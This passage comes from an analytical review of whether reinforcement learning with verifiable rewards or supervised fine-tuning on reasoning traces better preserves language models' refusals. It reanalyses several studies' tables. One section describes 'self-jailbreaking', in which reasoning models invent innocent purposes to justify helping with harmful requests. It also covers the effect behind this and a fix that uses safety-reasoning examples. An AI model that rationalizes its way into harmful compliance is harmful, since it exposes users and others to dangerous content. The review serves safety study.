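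Cho and colleagues used much smaller weights in their own training, 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model and 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter one. In the example, a model that always answered would have a KL of ln 10, or about 2.3, from the starting model. At a weight of 0.001, that drift lowers the objective by 0.0023, while the average reward rises by 0.9. The penalty is far too weak to preserve the refusal, so the model that maximizes the objective would practically never refuse.

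The example is a worst case, because nobody would deliberately reward answers to harmful prompts. It shows that the KL penalty offers almost no protection at these weights if reward and safety conflict. If RLVR does preserve refusals in practice, the reason is probably something else, such as training that stops long before the optimum or includes no harmful prompts. The theorems also do not model SFT, so they cannot show that RLVR is safer than SFT.

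### One set of weights for every prompt

The independence result is less reassuring than it appears. On an ordinary mathematics question every path is safe, so the covariance of safety and success is zero. The theorem then guarantees that the model's answers to mathematics questions will stay harmless, which was never in doubt.

Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward would be zero outside the target task. Every path for those prompts would then have the same w, and the best model would respond to them exactly as the starting model did. But this holds only if the KL penalty also covers those prompts. The training objective averages over only the training prompts, so a harmful prompt outside that set contributes neither reward nor penalty, and a model would score the same whether it refused or answered.

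Like Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem, the proof treats each prompt separately. But a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns from mathematics can affect how it responds to other requests.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured a case of this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models on competition mathematics with PPO, an RL algorithm, and told the models to reply "I don't know" when they could not answer. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0, so a wrong guess scored no worse than declining. On word problems with no solution, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the time before training and 8% after.

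After training on mathematics problems, all four models also declined fewer factual questions with no known answer, such as where all the aliens live. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 9% of these questions and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1%. When Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the two models declined 99% and 70% of the factual questions, respectively, even though the new problems were all mathematical.

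Admitting ignorance is different from refusing to help with a weapon, and a model could lose one behavior without losing the other. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding a model for answering mathematics questions can change whether it declines other prompts. The theorems exclude this effect by construction because they treat each prompt separately.

Song and colleagues did not train any models with SFT, so their result does not rank the methods. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports counts that suggest both methods can make a model decline fewer questions. After SFT on reasoning, the number of questions that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did not attempt fell from 1,136 to 103, and for a 32-billion-parameter one it fell from 2,492 to 63. DeepSeek's R1 left 81 questions unattempted, compared with 480 for the chat model DeepSeek-V3.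 The models differ in size and origin, and R1's training included SFT as well as RL, so the counts cannot show which method has the larger effect.

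## Refusals after verifiable-reward training and after trace training

Cho and colleagues ran the most direct test of the prediction, measuring harmful answers from eight fine-tuned models. Their results for individual models only partly support their conclusion that RLVR preserves safety while SFT erodes it. Trace SFT reduced safety more than RLVR did, but RLVR also made their largest chat model less safe while teaching it almost nothing new.

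### Eight models and 1,418 harmful prompts

All eight models are based on Qwen2.5, and six of them went through RLVR. Two of these come from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public recipe for training models on mathematics with RL, and a third, CodeR1, was trained on programming tasks. Cho and colleagues trained the other three on mathematics themselves, two with GRPO and one with REINFORCE++, a later variant of REINFORCE. For SFT, they used two existing public reasoning models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, which were trained on long reasoning traces written by a stronger model.

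Each model answered 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets: 1,000 from BeaverTails (a broad collection of harmful requests), 178 from I-CoNa (requests for hate speech), 40 from I-Controversial (prompts on polarizing subjects such as immigration), 100 from I-PhysicalSafety (instructions that could get someone hurt) and 100 from Q-Harm (harmful questions). Two automatic judges scored the answers. One rates harmfulness from 0 to 4. The other, the HarmBench classifier, labels each answer as harmful or not, which gives a harmful-response rate.

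Cho and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with its starting model on every prompt, then averaged the differences over all models trained by the same method. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Change in harmfulness score (0 to 4) | Change in harmful-response rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR, six models | −0.019 (−0.040 to 0.006) | −3.2 (−4.1 to −2.3) |
| Trace SFT, two models | +0.828 (0.784 to 0.871) | +24.8 (22.7 to 26.7) |

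The statistical test was only for an increase in average harm. Average harm clearly increased after SFT, with p-values below 0.001, but there was no sign of an increase after RLVR, with p-values of 0.97 and 1.00. However, an average can stay flat while some models get worse and others get better.

### The results for each model

The next table gives harmful-response rates on BeaverTails, scored with HarmBench, and the change in accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Cho and colleagues give no MATH500 score for CodeR1.

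| Starting model | Trained model | Method | Before | After | Change | MATH500 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo 7B | RLVR | 26.1% | 28.2% | +2.1 | +13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo Math-7B | RLVR | 62.6% | 52.6% | −10.0 | +16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Cho's REINFORCE++ run | RLVR | 62.6% | 38.0% | −24.6 | −5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CodeR1 | RLVR | 14.3% | 14.9% | +0.6 | – |
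| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Cho's 7B run | RLVR | 14.3% | 17.1% | +2.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Cho's 32B run | RLVR | 9.9% | 15.7% | +5.8 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThinker-32B | SFT | 9.9% | 27.5% | +17.6 | +11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1.1-32B | SFT | 9.9% | 50.3% | +40.4 | +10.0 |

The average for RLVR is negative only because of the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model gave harmful answers to most BeaverTails prompts before any further training, so it had few refusals to lose. Over all five prompt sets, the two models trained from it improved by an average of 14.6 points, while the other four RLVR models got worse by an average of 2.4.

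The REINFORCE++ run's improvement may be partly an artifact of the HarmBench classifier, which does not count vague or very short answers as harmful. The run's harmful-response rate fell by 24.6 points, but the other judge's score on the same prompts fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. The model also got worse at mathematics, so its answers to harmful requests may have become less useful without becoming refusals.

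Cho and colleagues' tables are also inconsistent about which model the REINFORCE++ run started from. Their list of models gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but their table of reasoning scores places the run under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is more likely, because the trained model's scores resemble that model's. If the starting model were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average change after RLVR would be an increase of 4.3 points instead of a decrease of 3.2.

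The cleanest comparison involves the three models that share Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as their starting point, since that model had been trained to refuse. Their harmful-response rates on each prompt set were:

| Prompt set | Prompts | Starting model | RLVR | OpenThinker | s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 1,000 | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 50.3% |
| I-CoNa | 178 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
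| I-Controversial | 40 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| I-PhysicalSafety | 100 | 16.0% | 14.0% | 35.0% | 29.0% |
| Q-Harm | 100 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 33.0% | 45.0% |
| All five | 1,418 | 9.8% | 13.8% | 25.0% | 44.1% |

On BeaverTails, the rate rose by more than half after RLVR. The increase is nearly four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance, and the other judge's score rose by almost five standard errors on the same prompts. On the other four sets combined, the rate stayed at about 9.5%. Those sets contain 418 prompts, enough that an increase as large as the one on BeaverTails would probably have been visible. RLVR therefore weakened the model's refusals of some kinds of request but not others.

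Both judges rank these three models in the order expected from the argument for RLVR. But the choice of traces mattered more than the choice between RLVR and SFT. On BeaverTails, OpenThinker was 11.8 points worse than the RLVR model, and s1.1 was 22.8 points worse than OpenThinker, although the two SFT models improved by similar amounts on mathematics.

### Unequal gains

The comparison is far from matched gain. The RLVR model learned much less than either SFT model:

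| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.5% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| After RLVR | 95.6% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.6% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 93.8% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

The RLVR model solved three more problems on MATH500 and about one more on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition. Both gains are small enough to be noise, whereas OpenThinker's AIME score more than quadrupled. We should not expect a method that hardly changes a model's mathematical performance to change its refusals much either.

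For each point gained on MATH500, the harmful-response rate on BeaverTails rose by 9.7 points with RLVR, 4.0 with s1.1 and 1.5 with OpenThinker. These ratios are too unreliable to show that RLVR is worse, because its MATH500 gain is so small and because the damage may come early in training and then level off. Still, the 32B results provide no evidence that RLVR is safer at equal gains.

The training problems were probably too easy. Cho and colleagues say they trained on GSM8K, though an appendix names the MATH training set instead. The 32B model already solved 95.5% of GSM8K's test questions before training, so it would have learned nothing from most of the GSM8K problems under GRPO. They also stopped the runs early.

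*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that the SimpleRL-Zoo recipe underperforms at 32 billion parameters, possibly because it uses the same questions as for 7-billion-parameter models. A stronger RL run at that size, which used an algorithm called DAPO, reached 91.6% on MATH500, the same score as s1.1. That run started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, not the chat model, so it can't simply replace Cho and colleagues' run. But RL can reach the SFT models' level on MATH500, so a comparison at matched gain is feasible.

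The best evidence for RLVR in these experiments comes from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. SimpleRL-Zoo raised its MATH500 score by 13.6 points, more than either SFT model gained, while its harmful-response rate on BeaverTails rose by only 2.1 points. However, Qwen2.5-7B is a pretrained model without a chat model's safety training, and Cho and colleagues did not test any SFT model trained from it.

### The opening of every reply

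In all the main safety tests, Cho and colleagues began the model's reply to the harmful request with the words "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. This is an unusual test of refusals, because the model can't open its reply with "I cannot", which is its easiest way to refuse. It can still refuse later in the reply.

The format could also favor one method, because Cho and colleagues had trained their own RLVR models with it, while the two SFT models came from other developers. It is unclear which method would benefit, since a familiar format might keep a model's behavior stable or might make the model treat a harmful request as another mathematics problem. When Cho and colleagues removed the step-by-step phrase for the 32B RLVR model, its harmfulness scores changed, so they kept the format constant across models. They did not repeat this check on the SFT models, so the size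 of the gap in ordinary chat use remains unknown.

### Long reasoning as a separate cause

The SFT models learned to reason at length, but the RLVR model probably did not, since its AIME score changed little. Long reasoning may itself weaken refusals. If so, the gap that Cho and colleagues report would reflect this difference in reasoning as well as the difference in training method.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained three pretrained models on two versions of the same 20,480 mathematics problems. Both versions included the same worked solutions, but only one included the long exploratory reasoning that came before them. They then tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts that Qi, Zeng and colleagues collected. Training with the long reasoning sharply increased harmful answers in all three models, while training without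 it increased them much less.

Before training, the models tended to give short refusals. Afterwards, they often opened with a warning, then reasoned that the request might be "for educational purposes" and gave harmful details. Such justifications appeared in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training without long reasoning and 67.3% after training with it.

Gains were again unequal, as Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 77.8% to 95.1% on MATH500 when trained with the long reasoning but only to 82.4% without it. Supervised training on mathematics therefore need not greatly damage refusals, but the model learned less from the less damaging version. Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same questions and for the same number of updates. SFT did better than GRPO on all five reasoning benchmarks. They compared the two methods only on reasoning and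 general abilities, so this promising design produced no result on safety.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes the same behavior in s1.1, the SFT model with the highest harmful-response rate in Cho and colleagues' experiments. Yong and Bach found that models trained on harmless mathematics or code could identify a request as harmful and still generate an innocent reason for it. Including a small amount of safety reasoning in the training data prevented this, which suggests that a developer could make trace SFT considerably safer without switching to RL.

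Reasoning can raise the rate of harmful answers without any further training. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a thinking stage, using the same weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports that turning thinking on increased the share of harmful final answers at all four sizes tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, though the smallest increase could be due to chance. These increases are much smaller than the 40.4-point rise for s1.1, so the thinking stage alone is unlikely to explain the SFT results. But they are similar in size to the entire increase after RLVR.

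If RLVR teaches a model to reason at length, it may cause some of the same harm as trace SFT. A stronger RL run than Cho and colleagues' could therefore narrow the gap between the two methods.

### Other studies that start from one model

None of the published experiments described here trains one copy of a safety-trained model with RLVR and another with trace SFT, brings both to the same performance gain, and then measures refusals. Chen and colleagues used the same starting models for both methods but averaged the results on their two safety datasets with results on other tasks. Audits of released reasoning models, such as *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), compare models with different training histories. A few other studies come closer to a controlled comparison of the two methods.

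In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) give the clearest evidence that RLVR on harmless arithmetic can make a model refuse less often while it learns the task. They took an early version of OLMo-2-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, and continued its pretraining on 500 million tokens of either ordinary web text or text about safety, which included harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers. The same SFT then taught both versions to refuse, and afterward they refused about equally often.

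Next they ran GRPO, rewarding the model for finding the greatest common divisor of two integers. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 59% in both versions. During this training, the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by 16.9 points in the web-text version and by 6.1 points in the safety-text version. The pattern was the same on a second task, the Countdown puzzle.

Lu and colleagues also trained both versions with direct preference optimization (DPO), which is off-policy because it learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. DPO lowered refusal by 32.2 points in the web-text version and 24.0 in the safety-text version, much more than GRPO did in both cases. The on-policy argument predicts a difference in this direction. But the two methods were trained on different tasks, DPO on general conversation and GRPO on arithmetic, and there was no SFT run on the arithmetic task.

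The experiment is limited evidence about harm for two reasons. First, the researchers measured refusals, mostly by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" near the start of an answer, and a 1-billion-parameter model that stops refusing may still say nothing dangerous. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in harmfulness between the two versions' answers. Second, the model was pretrained on only about 49 billion tokens. When the researchers repeated the DPO experiment on a version pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens, the advantage of the safety text fell from 9.1 points to about 0.5.

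Even so, two starting models that behaved almost identically lost refusals at very different rates under the same RL. A comparison of RLVR and SFT therefore needs to start both from exactly the same checkpoint. This is another reason to discount Cho and colleagues' pooled average, which combines four starting models for RLVR but only one for SFT.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether drift predicts the loss of safety as it seems to predict the loss of other abilities. They safety-trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model with RL, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00006, with and without LoRA. The further a model drifted from its safety-trained version, measured by KL per token, the lower its safety score, though larger models lost less. This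 result extends the forgetting law to safety behavior, at least within one kind of training.

Sabbaghi and colleagues also followed their safety training with SFT and with RL, but on different tasks. SFT used Alpaca and GSM8K, while RL used UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions whose answers a reward model can score. Their results therefore don't show which method preserves more safety behavior.

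The OLMo 3 family of open models offers another view, since its developers released checkpoints from several training routes that share one pretrained model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* gives the share of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse:

| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.0% |
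| Chat route, after SFT | 3.0% |
| Chat route, after SFT, DPO and RL | 3.9% |
| Reasoning route, after SFT | 8.9% |
| Reasoning route, after SFT, DPO and RL | 7.6% |
| RL on mathematics alone | 35.1% |

RL on mathematics alone left the pretrained model about as unsafe as before. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, its rate of unsafe responses rose slightly, from 35.4% to 39.2%. The pretrained model had little safety training to lose, so this is weak evidence about whether RL preserves refusals. In the reasoning route, the final unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was slightly lower than after SFT, but on AILuminate it was slightly higher (15.3% against 13.8%). The routes used different data and objectives, so the gap between the chat and reasoning models cannot be attributed to reasoning traces alone.

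### Supervised fine-tuning with gentler settings

Cho and colleagues' SFT models may also make SFT look worse than it needs to. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) revisited the case where Chen and colleagues found the most forgetting, Llama-3.1-8B trained on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain and lost essentially none of the model's earlier abilities. In a separate tool-use experiment, two SFT settings finished one point apart on the new task but more than nine points apart on the old ones.

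This weakens the earlier evidence that SFT must forget more. Chen and colleagues' slower runs had learned too little, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that smaller batches help because they let a model take many small steps in the same number of passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues also test whether the model still refuses harmful prompts and resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), but their main results average these with seven other categories.

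For refusals, the relevant test would be to tune trace SFT in the same way. Gentler settings may not work there, because reasoning traces are much longer than the answers in MMLU and tool use. Ren and colleagues found that models needed repeated passes over long traces before their reasoning improved broadly. A gentle run might therefore preserve refusals mainly by failing to teach the reasoning, so the test would need to report both refusals and reasoning performance.

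## Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning that became less safe

Some reasoning models trained with RL give more toxic, biased or harmful answers than ordinary chat models. To tell whether RL caused the difference, one has to check each model's training before the RL stage, which often included SFT on another model's reasoning.

### An audit of released models

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues compared ten reasoning models with five chat models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They sorted the reasoning models into three groups: SFT (three s1.1 models), GRPO (three models) and distillation (four models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs). The SFT and distilled groups were both trained on a stronger model's reasoning, but the s1.1 models were trained on only about 1,000 examples.

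The tests covered several kinds of behavior:

- **Toxicity:** The model continued 1,200 toxic passages, and Perspective, an automatic rating service, scored each continuation for toxicity.
- **Stereotyping:** The model agreed or disagreed with statements about groups of people, and another model judged the replies.
- **Moral questions:** The model had to say whether an action was wrong.
- **Recent news:** The model answered questions about events after its training data ended, where declining is the better response.
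- **Privacy:** The model saw people's personal details and had to respond to a request for one of them. Some prompts included three examples of disclosing such details ("hostile" examples) or of refusing to ("protective" examples).

The table averages the results within each group. The toxicity rows are average scores out of 100, and the others are percentages of responses.

| Measure | Chat models | SFT | GRPO | Distilled |
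|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity, told to be toxic | 34.2 | 49.2 | 44.9 | 45.1 |
| Toxicity, told not to be toxic | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyping, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Stereotyping, general jailbreak | 1.8 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Declined moral questions, neutral | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Declined moral questions, jailbreak | 0.5 | 78.1 | 12.7 | 21.4 |
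| Declined recent news questions | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |
| Leaked personal data, hostile examples | 96.5 | 88.2 | 81.3 | 49.7 |
| Leaked personal data, protective examples | 22.4 | 82.7 | 14.0 | 5.1 |

The SFT models were the most toxic, and the GRPO models were the worst on stereotyping. The SFT models' high refusal rates are a sign of damage, because the models declined 78% of moral questions under a jailbreak and 83% without one, and the smallest model declined every neutral question. The SFT models also leaked personal data in most cases, even after three examples of refusing to.

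None of these tests includes requests for help with something harmful. The audit's best-known result, a fall in the safety score from 80% to 20%, comes from HADES, a set of requests about violence, fraud and other harms. But Kini and colleagues ran HADES only on chat models and distilled models, so the result provides no evidence about RL. Their summary chart combines the HADES result with stereotyping results from the GRPO models and toxicity results from the SFT models, so no single group of models shows every decline in the chart.

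The group averages also don't account for differences in the baselines. Two of the three GRPO models in the toxicity test are 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, whose chat baseline had a toxicity score of only 8.6, while the SFT group includes models whose baselines scored 32.6 and 27.4. Compared with each model's own baseline, toxicity under neutral instructions rose by an average of 21.7 points for GRPO, 18.0 for SFT and 0.3 for the distilled models. RL looks worst by this measure, so its ranking against SFT depends on how one averages.

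### Where the audited models came from

Comparing a model with its baseline isolates the effect of training only if the model was trained from that baseline. The smallest GRPO model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, was trained from a different model. According to FriendliAI's *DeepScaleR Overview*, a copy of the release notes on a model-hosting site, the developers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the distilled models in the audit, and ran GRPO on about 40,000 math problems.

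The distilled model did not start from the audit's baseline either. According to SiliconFlow's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B*, DeepSeek built it from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 800,000 samples that R1 had written. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind that model, lists it as a base model, separate from the instruction-tuned version, and advises against using the series for anything except mathematics. The full sequence is:

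Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B → SFT on R1's samples → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → GRPO → DeepScaleR-1.5B

The audit's baseline, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, is not part of this sequence. The difference between DeepScaleR and the baseline therefore combines the effects of a different starting model without a chat model's safety training, a large amount of trace SFT, and RL. Comparing DeepScaleR with the distilled model isolates the RL stage. The next table uses the audit's results for the four models of this size, in the same units as before.

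| Measure | Chat model | s1.1 (SFT) | R1-Distill | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 accuracy | 49.8 | 42.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 6.7 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 11.9 | 40.4 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Stereotyping, neutral instructions | 16.0 | 15.6 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Declined recent news questions | 29.1 | 57.4 | 13.5 | 13.9 |
| Declined moral questions, jailbreak | 0.0 | 99.5 | 41.5 | 33.0 |
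| Leaked personal data, hostile examples | 96.3 | 77.6 | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| Leaked personal data, protective examples | 42.2 | 88.0 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

DeepScaleR is about twice as toxic as the chat model, but RL added only 0.3 points to the distilled model's toxicity score. DeepScaleR also scores 27 points higher than the chat model on stereotyping, but 23 of those points were there before RL. RL substantially improved its mathematics, raising its AIME score by 27 points in the audit and by about 14 in *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, another copy of the release notes. That copy gives the distilled model a higher starting score of 28.8%.

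RL made the model somewhat worse on two of the attack tests. The rate at which it leaked personal data after hostile examples rose by 10.5 points, and the rate at which it declined moral questions under a jailbreak fell by 8.5 points. These changes may reflect a real loss of safety from RL, although declining a moral question is not the same as refusing a harmful request. The distilled model had little chat-style safety training to begin with, so small changes here do not show that RL would preserve the safety behavior of a well-trained chat model.

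A shared starting model also undermines Kini and colleagues' evidence that GRPO itself raises toxicity. They tested DeepCoder-1.5B, which its developers trained on programming instead of mathematics, and its toxicity score of 23.9 was close to DeepScaleR's 23.6. They concluded that GRPO-style training was responsible, whatever the subject. But Agentica's *DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview* shows that DeepCoder and DeepScaleR started from the same distilled model, which scored 23.3 before either RL run. A simpler explanation is that both models inherited their toxicity from it.

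The GRPO group's high stereotyping rate has a similar explanation. The group averaged 14.4% under neutral instructions, but its three models scored 43.0%, 0.0% and 0.2%. The 43.0% came from DeepScaleR, and the distilled model it was built from had already reached 39.0%. The model that scored 0.2% is a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepCoder, which also came from a distilled model, according to Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*.

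Among the GRPO models, the two Qwen3 models show the largest increases in toxicity, 27 and 26 points, but neither has a sound baseline. The audit compares both with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which is dated July 2025. Qwen released the original Qwen3-4B in April 2025, so it cannot have trained that model from the later one. The other, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, appears to be a parallel release for a different style of answering. The gaps may therefore reflect different training recipes as much as the effect of RL. A better baseline for the original Qwen3-4B would have been the same weights with thinking switched off.

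### Drift on safety-related prompts

Kini and colleagues also measured KL divergence on some of the prompts they used to test safety, so drift on those prompts doesn't have to be inferred from drift on mathematics questions. They measured reverse KL by sampling answers from each reasoning model and comparing the answers' probabilities under that model and under Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For comparison, the first column gives the same measure for the chat model relative to its pretrained version.

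| Prompts | Chat tuning | GRPO (DeepScaleR) | Distilled | SFT (s1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 13.4 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 294 |
| Moral questions, neutral | 8.6 | 19.3 | 26.6 | 410 |
| Moral questions, jailbreak | 9.5 | 22.6 | 31.8 | 430 |
| Toxic passages, neutral | 23.4 | 346 | 357 | 474 |

SFT has the largest KL on every row, and by far the largest on the news and moral questions. This fits the general finding that RL and ordinary SFT differ in drift, but supports it only weakly, because there is one model per method and the chat model is not the starting point of the GRPO or distilled model. The columns therefore show how far each model is from a related model, which may differ greatly from how far training moved it.

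DeepScaleR is slightly closer to the chat model than the distilled model is on every row, so RL did not move it further from ordinary chat behavior on these prompts. RL could still have changed the model a lot, since two models can be equally far from a third and also far from each other. Kini and colleagues did not report the KL between DeepScaleR and the distilled model, which would measure that change.

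The s1.1 model appears to have been trained from a chat model, but the training failed. Its MATH500 score fell from 49.8% to 42.4%, and it solved no AIME problems. It drifted a long way (KL of 294 to 474) without gaining anything, so a comparison with DeepScaleR is far from matched on gain.

The size of the KL also depends on the task. The toxicity prompts ask for about 150 words and the news questions for a short exact answer, so part of the difference between 346 and 8.5 may come from length. Reasoning adds a further complication, because total KL divides into two parts:

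KL(reasoning and answer) = KL(reasoning) + average KL(answer, given the reasoning)

A model that starts writing out its thoughts can have a very large first term even if its answers stay the same. Low KL does not guarantee safety either. On news questions, DeepScaleR had a KL of only 8.5, less than the difference that chat tuning makes, yet it declined to answer 13.9% of questions about recent events while the chat model declined 29.1%. Kini and colleagues describe their KL analysis as diagnostic and do not claim that drift caused the declines.

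### Reasoning that talks a model out of refusing

The second apparent counterexample, the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found in s1.1 and other models, does involve harmful requests. Without any trick from the user, the model generates its own justification for helping, typically that the user has an innocent purpose or that the situation is fictional.

They gave nine reasoning models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, and allowed each model 500 tokens of thinking. GPT-5 rated the final answers from 1 to 5, and they counted anything above 1 as harmful. That threshold is low, since a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail scores a 2. Qi, Zeng and colleagues counted only a 5 as harmful, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

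The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the non-reasoning versions. GPT-5 also searched the reasoning for self-jailbreaking, meaning sentences that excuse a request. On 250 examples that the researchers labeled by hand, 93.9% of the traces GPT-5 flagged contained such a sentence, and it flagged 93.0% of all the traces that contained one. Self-jailbreaking accompanied 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so many of the failures must have other causes.

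The table sorts the models by their listed training method.

| Model | Listed training | Started from |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (7B, 14B and 32B) | SFT | Qwen2.5 chat models |
| R1-Distill (Qwen 7B and Llama 8B) | SFT | Qwen and Llama 3.1 models |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | SFT and RL | Phi-4-mini |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning (1.5B) | RL | A distilled R1 model |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | RL | Qwen3-14B-Base |
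| rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B | Unknown | Qwen3 |

All groups gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time. Yong and Bach do not give an average for each training method, but they report an exact rate of 80.2% for the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model. The two models listed under RL alone gave harmful answers at least 60% of the time, so the study might seem to show that RL offers no protection.

Neither RL model is a fair test, however. According to a footnote, Nvidia trained Nemotron from a distilled R1 model, so Nemotron went through the same large SFT stage as DeepScaleR. That distilled model was derived from Qwen2.5-Instruct according to the footnote, but from the mathematics model according to SiliconFlow. Either way, Nemotron's safety loss may have happened before RL began.

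In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained UniReason with GRPO from Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model. Yong and Bach list its base only as "Qwen3". If the rate below 5% comes from the chat version of Qwen3, the increase mostly reflects the difference between a model with safety training and one that never had it.

UniReason could still provide a much better test, because Huan and colleagues also trained SFT versions from the same pretrained model on the same problems. The table compares UniReason with the SFT version trained on thinking traces from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model.

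| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B-Base | After SFT on traces | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

RL and SFT improved mathematics by nearly the same amount, but only SFT damaged the other abilities. Huan and colleagues also measured a much smaller KL divergence from the base model after RL than after SFT, on both reasoning and non-reasoning tasks. This is some of the best evidence that RL forgets less than SFT for a similar gain, and it comes from a larger model than the early experiments. But Yong and Bach tested only the RL version for harmful answers. Running the same 313 requests on the base model and the SFT versions would show whether RL's advantage extends to safety, at least for a model that starts without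 chat training.

The UniReason model drifted little and followed instructions as well as before, but it still gave harmful answers to most of the requests, so those two things together are not enough to make a reasoning model safe.

### Whether self-jailbreaking is a kind of forgetting

Yong and Bach argue that self-jailbreaking differs from forgetting because the models still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of cases, the models correctly identify the request as harmful in their reasoning. Three of the models also labeled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe when asked directly to classify them. If training mainly teaches a model to find reasons to help, RL could do this just as SFT could, and keeping the model close to its starting point might not prevent it.

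In the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model, they found directions in the internal activations that correspond to willingness to comply and to how harmful a request seems. In 102 cases of self-jailbreaking, they compared each excusing sentence with a replacement generated at the same point. The excuses raised the compliance score by an average of 3.1 and lowered perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacements changed both by 0.2 or less. Pushing the activations back toward higher perceived harm after an excuse restored many refusals.

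But at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, its compliance score was already much higher than its chat model's. Part of the damage therefore came before the excuses and looks more like the ordinary effect of fine-tuning. This analysis is of an SFT model, so it is unclear whether the same process operates in models trained with RL.

Yong and Bach found none of the most common excusing phrases in s1.1's training set, so the training data did not teach the excuses directly. They retrained s1.1 with 50 added examples of reasoning about safety, and its harmful-response rate on the 313 requests fell from 80.2% to 4.9% with no loss of reasoning performance. On a harder set of jailbreak prompts, the rate fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained an excuse in the reasoning.

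The improvement from those 50 examples is larger than any gap between RL and SFT in the experiments described so far, but Yong and Bach did not try the examples in an RL run.

### Four explanations for the counterexamples

The cases where an RL-trained model became less safe fall into a few groups, including two from the earlier discussion of rewards and refusals.

| Case | Most likely explanation |
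|---|---|
| DeepScaleR and DeepCoder | An SFT stage before RL |
| Nemotron | An SFT stage before RL |
| UniReason | A starting model with little safety training |
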